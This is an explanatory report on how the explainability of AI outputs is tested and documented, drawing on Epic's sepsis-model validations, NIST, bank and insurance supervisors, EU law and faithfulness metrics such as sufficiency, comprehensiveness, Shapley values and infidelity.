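# Testing whether AI outputs can be explained, and what model documentation should record about testing

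## What it means to explain an output, and who relies on the test record

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the extent to which someone can tell a particular person, for a particular purpose, why a model produced an output. The explanation may be numbers, a short list of reasons or a paragraph of prose. Model documentation is the written record that accompanies a model and describes what the developer built it to do, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests. Regulators, buyers and users often ask for both explanations and documentation, because the organisation that uses a model is often not the one that built it.

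Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model are in this position. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software in the United States, along with a model that predicts sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. A nurse who gets an alert will want to know why the model flagged that patient, and the hospital's managers need to know whether the model works on their patients.

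Wong and colleagues studied the managers' question at four US health systems, using data from 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. To make the sites comparable, they set each threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

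| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which is a fair summary of the second version. Michigan could not have learned from that range that seven in eight flagged patients would not have sepsis, or that a threshold of 37, right for Emory, would miss many more of Michigan's cases. A higher AUROC also does not mean that alerts are more trustworthy. The model separated patients best at MetroHealth, but sepsis was so rare there that a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon.

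A bank that buys a credit model faces the same two questions, with a refused applicant in place of the patient. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework covering credit decisions, vendor risk, testing and documentation.

### Forms of explanation

An invented model, far simpler than Epic's, is enough to show the main forms. Suppose it uses only blood lactate (in millimoles per litre) and heart rate (in beats per minute):

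z = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80), and risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A patient with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 110 has z = −0.7, which gives a risk of 33%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, staff are notified.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share in the output, measured against a point of comparison. Here that is a reference patient with a lactate of 1 and a heart rate of 80, whose z is −3.2 and whose risk is 4%. The two patients' z values differ by 2.5, of which lactate accounts for 1.6 and heart rate for 0.9. A list of *selected reasons* gives only the largest items, without numbers, such as "raised lactate, fast heart rate". Refusal letters from lenders often take this form. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. In this case, a lactate of 2.1 would have brought the risk down to 19% and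 prevented the alert. A heart rate of 87 would also have prevented it. An explanation in *prose* can include any of this information or none of it.

Even for a model this small, the explanation depends on choices that the formula does not determine. If the reference patient has a lactate of 2 instead of 1, lactate's contribution falls to 0.8 while heart rate's stays at 0.9. Heart rate then becomes the main reason for the alert, though the model and the patient are the same. The counterfactual is not unique either, and it does not show how to treat the patient, because lowering a patient's heart rate with a drug would stop the alert without treating any infection.

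Anyone can check these statements against the formula, because the model is simple enough to read. Epic's first version was the same kind of model, a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum whose weights the training procedure keeps small. The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Nobody can understand such a sum by reading it, so explaining it requires a separate procedure after training (a *post-hoc* explanation), such as changing the inputs and recording how the score moves, or fitting a simple model that imitates the original near a single case. The resulting explanation is a description of the model and, unlike the formula, can be wrong about it.

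That is a good reason to want readable models, but it does not show that they work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an outside test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the opaque second version beat the first on every measure. Part of that gain may have come from fitting the second version to each site's own data, which the first did not allow, so the comparison does not show that opacity made the model more accurate. Even so, a hospital choosing on readability alone would have picked the worse model.

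### What a test of an explanation can check

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and later work still uses the distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Usefulness is a separate property, the extent to which an explanation helps its reader do something, such as spot an error or contest a decision.

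An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful to the person who reads it. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues list as a possible reason for its poor results. An explanation that attributed most of a patient's score to an antibiotic order might describe the model perfectly, but it would tell nothing new to the doctor who had just written the order.

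The opposite failure, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model, is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes out reasons for a model's decisions. If such a program were attached to a sepsis model, it might write that high lactate and falling blood pressure suggest infection, because clinicians write that sort of thing, even when the score depended on the antibiotic order. The text would be fluent and medically sensible, but nothing in the program's training ties it to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

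Language models have a newer form of the same problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the reasoning text a model prints before its answer may be a valid way to reach that answer without being the computation that produced it.

Many tests measure plausibility but call it something else. Researchers often compare the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, or ask people what they think of the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists both as measures of plausibility. A high score means the explanation resembles what a person would have pointed to, so if the model relied on something else, a more faithful explanation would score worse. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and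 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

### The provider, the deployer and the person affected

A provider develops a model and supplies it to others, and a deployer puts it to use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two divided the work at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Epic developed the second version of its sepsis model on data from three other health systems and fixed the architecture, inputs and training settings. The hospital system matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. It then ran the model silently from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians.

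Epic therefore knows why it designed the model as it did and how the model performed elsewhere. It makes the full details of the development strategy available to its customers, so the hospital can learn more about the model than a patient or an outside researcher can. The hospital also knows local conditions that Epic cannot know in advance. For example, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and how often that matters depends on how fast the local laboratory works. Wong and colleagues found that this affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

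Provider and deployer may define a correct prediction differently. When University of Michigan researchers published their test of the first version in 2021, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes alone, which the researcher thought too imprecise to matter clinically (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition can change the result. On the same 198,494 encounters, the second version's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition that the hospital had trained it on, and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition. A provider's accuracy figure is almost impossible to interpret without its definition of the outcome.

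People further down the chain know more about the individual patient and less about the model. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the model performs across a population. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives this as the reason the first version's failings went unrecognised in routine use. The patient may know of a mistake in their record that nobody else in the chain can see, but may not know that a model read the record.

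### Whether a test result carries over

A provider's tests are worth most to a deployer whose setting resembles the one where the provider ran them. To judge the resemblance, a deployer can start with the *intended use*, which is the task, users and setting for which the provider says it designed the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2023), uses an international standard's definition of validation, which refers to "a specific intended use or application". Under that definition, nobody can validate a model in general. For example, when Dutta and colleagues tested how well the sepsis model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, its AUROC varied by setting, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

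*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. It can occur without anyone making a mistake. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases and 39% of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than infections that start in hospital. If so, moving the model from Emory to Michigan would lower its performance even with no change to the software.

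The direct check is *external validation*, which measures performance on data from a place or time that the developer did not use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools performed worse, and varied more, in outside studies than in the company's own figures. Such a study is still suited only to particular uses. All four sites in Wong and colleagues' study had fitted the model to their past records before switching it on, so the results don't show how the model would perform at a hospital that skips that step.

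Many deployers rely on the provider's record instead of measuring for themselves. Among US hospitals with machine learning in their record systems in 2024, 70.7% said they evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them (*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*). *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that well-resourced health systems check more often than rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas. The hospitals with the fewest resources for local testing depend most on the provider's documentation.

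### MEASURE 2.9 of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI systems. It divides their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping establishes the context of use, and measuring tests the system against that context. MEASURE 2.9 covers both the nurse's question and the managers' question. It calls for a model that is "explained, validated, and documented", with its output interpreted in the context that the organisation mapped.

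The clause about context matters because the same alert can mean different things at different sites. At the study's threshold, a patient with an alert has about a one in eight chance of sepsis at Michigan and about a one in four chance in Oregon. An attribution can show the nurse which inputs raised a score, and an AUROC can show the managers how well the scores rank patients, but neither gives that chance. NIST makes a similar distinction between explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did and what the output means to its user.

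NIST publishes suggestions for each item in an online companion, the Playbook. For MEASURE 2.9, NIST's *Measure* chapter recommends inherently explainable models where possible, such as decision trees, rule-based models and penalised regression. Epic's first version would have qualified as inherently explainable. Because explanations may summarise a complex system inaccurately, NIST advises organisations to use several explanation methods and to test the results for fidelity, consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation. It also suggests recording the model type, inputs, training and evaluation data, proposed uses and decision thresholds, reporting errors separately for relevant groups, and checking for changes over time. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST asks buyers how they will ensure that a system created by a third party can be explained.

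The advice is sensible but leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. NIST suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". They can judge whether an explanation is clear, but a nurse or patient cannot check whether it describes the model accurately, so a favourable answer is mostly evidence of plausibility. The Playbook entry lists fidelity as a separate property to test, but it sets no measure or pass mark. NIST also says the suggested actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them. Readers therefore learn little from an organisation's claim to follow MEASURE 2.9 unless they can see which tests it ran.

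The text is also about to change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MEASURE 2.9 is not about any of these topics, but the revision could conceivably affect the Playbook's advice to report errors by demographic group. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), for public comment. The emblem on the announcement still shows the four functions. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

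## What laws and supervisors require to be explained, and how they check

NIST's framework is voluntary, but a US lender that turns someone down for credit must legally give reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B requires the "principal" reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low.

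The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system made the decision, they must be factors the system scored. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of a car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

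Suppose a lender uses a model that rejects a woman's credit application mainly because she opened three credit accounts in six months, but her letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The letter is specific and easy to understand, but it breaks the law because it misstates the main reason. Neither she nor an examiner who reads only the letters can tell. Detecting the violation requires comparing the letter with the model, or at least checking the lender's procedure for turning scores into reasons.

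The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. In 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason. The circulars interpret the regulation without adding duties, so a lender owes accurate reasons whether or not the bureau keeps the circulars in force.

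Lenders also have a motive to choose reasons that sound right. *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*, written by lawyers for Law360, warned firms that regulators were more likely to scrutinise reasons that are vague, confusing or "not intuitive to consumers". The advice is sensible for vague wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the commentary's example of the car. If the model did rely on something odd, the accurate reason will attract questions.

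### Supervision of bank models in the United States

A model that misjudges risk can cost a bank a lot of money, so supervisors have long published guidance on model risk management, meaning how a bank approves, tests and monitors its models. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Fed expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

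The new guidance leaves out generative AI, such as chatbots that write text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as starting a payment. The OCC says in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that this is because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. A federal rule already stops OCC examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Banks usually follow such documents closely anyway, as Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

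The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 OCC handbook that dealt with explainability directly. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook required determining whether the model's level of explainability was appropriate to its use. The OCC's summary of the replacement mentions conceptual soundness, testing and the analysis of outcomes, but not explainability.

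The OCC wrote its November 2026 framework for examiners mainly with generative and agentic systems in mind, so it covers much of what the April guidance omits. It uses the term "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. Examiners are to focus more on the consequences of a failure than on the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to classify a system's risk, along with reversibility, customer impact and several others. The OCC acknowledges in the framework that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but the framework, like the April guidance, creates no enforceable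 requirement.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). Existing law already covers most of the first demand, since Regulation B applies whatever technology the lender uses, and the OCC says AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The audits would be the main addition, because an auditor with access to the model could catch the false letter about income.

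### Canada's guideline and the unwilling vendor

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers explainability in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions. Before building a model, its owner should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a "black box" would need other controls. The institution then sets explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and the possible effect on customers. At deployment, staff should give the explanations to the people who need them.

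Reviewers independent of the developers check the result. Under the guideline, their reviews "may include" evaluating the level of explainability, which covers confirming that outputs are "appropriately explainable". A review could therefore skip this step, and OSFI doesn't specify how to measure whether outputs are "appropriately" explainable. An institution that set no explainability requirement for a high-risk model would clearly be out of line with the guideline, but one that set a weak requirement and met it would be much harder to fault. The approver can also accept a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls or the people responsible justify its use.

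The appendix lists what an institution must record about each model that carries more than negligible risk, including its data sources, approved uses, limitations and the date of its last review. The list has no entry for the explanation method or any test of it, so a supervisor who wants to know about either has to ask for the review itself.

Many of these models come from vendors, and during the consultation the industry asked what to do when vendors will not share enough documentation. OSFI answered that it had made no change "to account for, or accommodate, unwilling vendors". Each institution must make sure it gets adequate documentation. OSFI also refused a grace period for validating vendors' updates after deployment, but an institution may adopt an exceptions policy that allows specific, limited uses before validation is complete.

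This puts the responsibility in the right place, since the institution chose the vendor. But it gives the institution no power over the vendor except the threat to buy elsewhere, which is weak when every supplier keeps the same things secret. When firms raised the problem of proprietary techniques and training data, OSFI replied that they should have controls to assess whether the product gives an appropriate response. A bank can do that by testing outputs, without learning why the product gave them.

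Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare the different choices other supervisors have made. The US guidance of 2011 accepted that a bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models. Japan's supervisor allows validation on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule, which is that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Read literally, this rule would exclude almost any commercial language model, because banks do not know how the provider trained it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it.

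### Explainability against performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. They use "explainability" to mean why a model produced an output and "interpretability" to mean how it did so, the reverse of NIST's usage.

A review of six guidance documents from five countries found that only a couple mention explainability by name. The rest imply it through duties that depend on somebody being able to explain a model and its outputs. For example, several expect board members to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and an independent validator has to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, the staff who used a model were supposed to question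 its assumptions when its outputs did not make sense.

Someone can attribute the output of a regression with ten inputs to particular inputs, but nobody can conclusively do this for combinations of inputs in a deep neural network, because it has thousands of parameters or far more and they interact in non-linear ways. A strict reading of the guidance would therefore exclude such models. Models that update themselves are also difficult to supervise, because the rules require approval for a model change and it is unclear what counts as one. OSFI says each institution should set its own criteria for a material change.

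Risk ratings worsen the conflict. Supervisors expect more scrutiny for riskier models, and opacity can raise a model's rating. The authors call it "somewhat ironic" that the demand for an explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain.

Post-hoc explanations are not sufficient, because they can misrepresent the model and can change drastically after a small change in the input. The authors suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for complex models, to serve the different people who need explanations. They also want firms to set acceptable standards of explainability for each kind of use.

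Their more controversial proposal is to let firms use some complex models that do not fully meet those standards. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would take into account how risky the use was. The firm would also have to accept safeguards, such as:

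- frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether outputs stay consistent under varying conditions
- continuous monitoring, better data controls and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a relevant flaw appears

For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests confining complex models to certain kinds of risk or imposing a stricter *output floor*. Under the existing Basel III floor, a bank that uses its own models cannot report total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. With a floor of 85% (a figure invented for this example), it would have to use €85 billion, so its own models would reduce the total by €15 billion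 instead of €27.5 billion. The bank could still use an opaque model, but it would gain less from it, and a mistake in the model would do less damage to its capital.

The proposal is reasonable where the bank bears the risk, but it does much less for customers. Extra capital absorbs the losses from bad loans but does not help someone the model wrongly refused. A consistency test will pass a model that refuses the same people for the same bad reason every time. The paper notes that existing guidance on model risk contains little about a firm's responsibilities to affected customers, and calls for that to change. It does not explain how a waiver would fit with a law like Regulation B, which has no exemption for accurate models.

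The trade also assumes that the opaque model is better. Complex models do not necessarily predict more accurately, according to a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute cited in the paper. The paper sensibly suggests that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two across scenarios with substantially different inputs.

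### The case for restricting opaque models

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) is more willing to restrict such models. Its 2025 guidance, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, gives insurers the option of deploying only simple, explainable systems. Insurers could consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools have limitations. The worry is partly financial, because an insurer that cannot explain its model may not notice that it is charging too little for some risks until the claims arrive, which can take years. Good performance on past data would offer little protection, because the data would not yet include those claims.

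Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, argues more generally that nobody can critically assess a result that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce. Bank regulators made a similar point in 2001, when they were preparing to let banks use internal models to calculate capital. They wrote that a "black box" that the bank's own staff did not understand well would give no confidence in its estimates. Basel III later withdrew the most advanced modelling options for certain risks and added floors. Supervisors who grant waivers for opaque models today may likewise have to withdraw some of them.

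Restricting which types of model are allowed also has a weakness, because a model that is simple in form can still be hard to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, and a decision tree can easily have hundreds. Allowing only decision trees and regressions would therefore not guarantee that anyone understood the model.

The insurance supervisors mention a compromise that deserves more attention, in which a firm uses the complex model only to challenge and adjust a conventional one. For example, a neural network might show that an insurer's pricing table undercharges a group of drivers. An actuary would investigate and, if the finding was confirmed, change the table. The premium would still come from the table, so the insurer could explain it exactly. The insurer would lose some of the complex model's advantage, but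 where the law gives a person the right to a reason, this seems a better starting point than a waiver.

### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation of an automated decision rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is made solely by automated means and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

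The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A company fails this test if it describes every step of the process in detail or merely hands over a complex mathematical formula. Both might be perfectly faithful to the model, but few people could use them to contest a decision, which is the purpose of the right. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and where any one of several changes would have altered the result, as in the invented sepsis model, the company chooses which one to mention.

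Companies often object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The court ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can look at material that the customer never sees, so it could notice if the explanation does not match the model.

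The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but in an earlier case, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. People can demand an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and no other EU law already gives them that right.

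The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This differs from what had to be explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A bank could truthfully say that its loan officer relied mostly on the credit score and also considered the applicant's job, without knowing why the score was low. The bank would plainly breach the article if it refused to say what part the score played. It is less clear whether the requirement that the explanation be "clear and meaningful" obliges the bank to find out from its provider what produced the score. The Act separately requires providers to give deployers information that helps them interpret a system's output.

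The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### What a check consists of

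Bank examiners mostly work with questions and documents. In June 2026 people familiar with the process told The Daily Record (2026) that AI came up in every US bank examination, in writing and in conversation, but that regulators were still learning how banks used it and were not yet prescriptive. State regulators went further in September, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could reach far more institutions than the OCC's framework. It also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026), which the federal guidance of April does not.

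Questions and documents are good evidence of how a bank is organised, and can show whether it knows which models it has, who approved them and whether anyone considered explainability. To check whether an explanation is true of the model, an examiner needs something more, such as a demonstration. Seeing the output respond to a change in income, for example, tells the examiner something about the model regardless of what the documentation contains. FINMA comes closer to this kind of check. Where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, staff or the supervisor, it examined explainability in greater depth, looking at what drives an application's results and how the application behaves under different conditions.

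Software can do some of the checking. AI Verify, a toolkit that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, combines technical tests with a checklist. For explainability, the user supplies a model and test data, and the toolkit uses a method called SHAP to calculate feature attributions and charts the inputs that influenced the model most. For the checklist, the company provides documentary evidence of good practice, such as preferring models that can explain their decisions or are interpretable by default.

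A SHAP chart from AI Verify can help a tester see whether a credit model relies heavily on postcode. It does not test the company's explanations, because the toolkit generates its own explanations. If the company uses a different procedure to produce the reasons it sends customers, those reasons could all be wrong without affecting the report. The SHAP values also depend on a point of comparison, as in the lactate example, and the toolkit sets no pass mark for them.

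The most demanding text on explanations is a 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It sets objectives for companies seeking approval for systems that assist pilots or air traffic controllers. The company must first identify who needs an explanation and of what, then design explanations that are clear, suited to the user's expertise and the situation, and available when the user needs them. The explanation should also let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. A separate objective requires the company to ensure that the explanation is valid, and EASA lets the company propose how to demonstrate this.

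The table compares these rules and tests by showing what would happen under each to a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model, such as the woman's false letter about income.

| Rule or test | What the checker has to work with | Would the false explanation fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Letters, and the lender's records if an examiner asks for them | Yes in law, but only a comparison with the model would reveal it |
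| OSFI's Guideline E-23 | Policies, model records and independent reviews | Only if a reviewer chose to test for it |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The explanation, and disputed trade secrets if the case reaches an authority or court | Yes, if someone brings a complaint and the authority or court looks closely |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer's account of the system's role | Possibly not, if the account of the system's role is correct |
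| AI Verify | The toolkit's own attributions and the company's process documents | No, because the toolkit does not examine the company's explanations |
| EASA's objectives | The applicant's evidence that its explanations are valid | Yes, if that evidence is good enough to expose it |

Guideline E-23 and AI Verify's checklist mostly check procedure. A bank can choose an explanation method, record why it chose it and have an independent reviewer approve it without anyone establishing that the method describes the model correctly. Regulation B and the GDPR do require the explanation to be true, but the person who receives it is the least able to check. EASA asks for proof in advance, from the party with the best access to the model and the strongest interest in a favourable result. None of the six sets a level of accuracy that an explanation must reach, and as long as researchers disagree about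 how to measure accuracy, a supervisor would have trouble defending any particular threshold.

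## How faithfulness is defined and measured

Researchers broadly agree that a faithful explanation reflects what the model does, but the formulas they use to measure this can produce opposite results for the same explanation. In an invented example, a lender's model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant's card use is high, and whether they have recently defaulted on a debt. One applicant has both problems, and the lender refuses her a loan. Her letter gives high card use as the only reason.

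Whether the letter is faithful depends on how the model combines the two inputs. Model A refuses anyone who has either problem, while Model B refuses only people who have both. The score, s, is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. A tester removes an input by setting it to zero, which treats the applicant as if she did not have that problem.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, defines two measures for explanations that pick out part of the input. Let x be the full application and R the stated reasons.

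sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps the stated reasons and removes everything else. Lower is better, because a small fall means the reasons support the output by themselves. Under model A, high card use alone still leads to a refusal, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. Under model B, it leads to an approval, so sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible result.

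comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the stated reasons and keeps everything else. Higher is better, because a large fall means the output depended on those reasons. Under model A, the default still leads to a refusal after the card use is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result here. Under model B, the refusal disappears and comprehensiveness is 1.

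A letter that named both problems would score perfectly on both measures under either model. An explanation that listed every input would too, so these scores are only comparable between explanations of similar length. *ERASER* therefore fixes the length at the average number of words that human annotators marked, or averages the scores over several lengths. It also reports scores for randomly chosen words, which readers need in order to judge whether a method's score is any good. In one test on film reviews, the words that an explanation method called LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words.

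### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a way of producing attributions, though people often treat it as the standard for judging them. It comes from a 1953 rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. For input j out of d inputs:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include j, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. In words, the procedure adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the score changes when j is added, and averages that change over all possible orders.

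Two inputs can be added in two orders. Under model A, card use raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, while under model B it raises the score by 0 if first and by 1 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives card use and the default 0.5 each in both models, which removes the information that distinguishes model A from model B.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for attributions. A tester changes the input by various amounts I and computes:

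infidelity = average of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

The term φ·I multiplies each input's attribution by the change in that input and adds up the results. This sum is used to predict how much the score changes when the inputs change, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions.

The letter gives a reason without a number, so suppose its explanation assigns an attribution of 1 to card use and 0 to the default. The tester removes card use, then the default, then both, and weights the three changes equally. The attributions predict falls of 1, 0 and 1 in the model's output. The actual falls are 0, 0 and 1 for model A, and 1, 1 and 1 for model B. For each model, one of the three predictions is off by 1, so infidelity is 1/3. Shapley values give a lower infidelity of 1/6 for both models.

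| Measure | Ideal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of "high card use" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of "high card use" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity of giving card use all the credit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values (card use, default) | none | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

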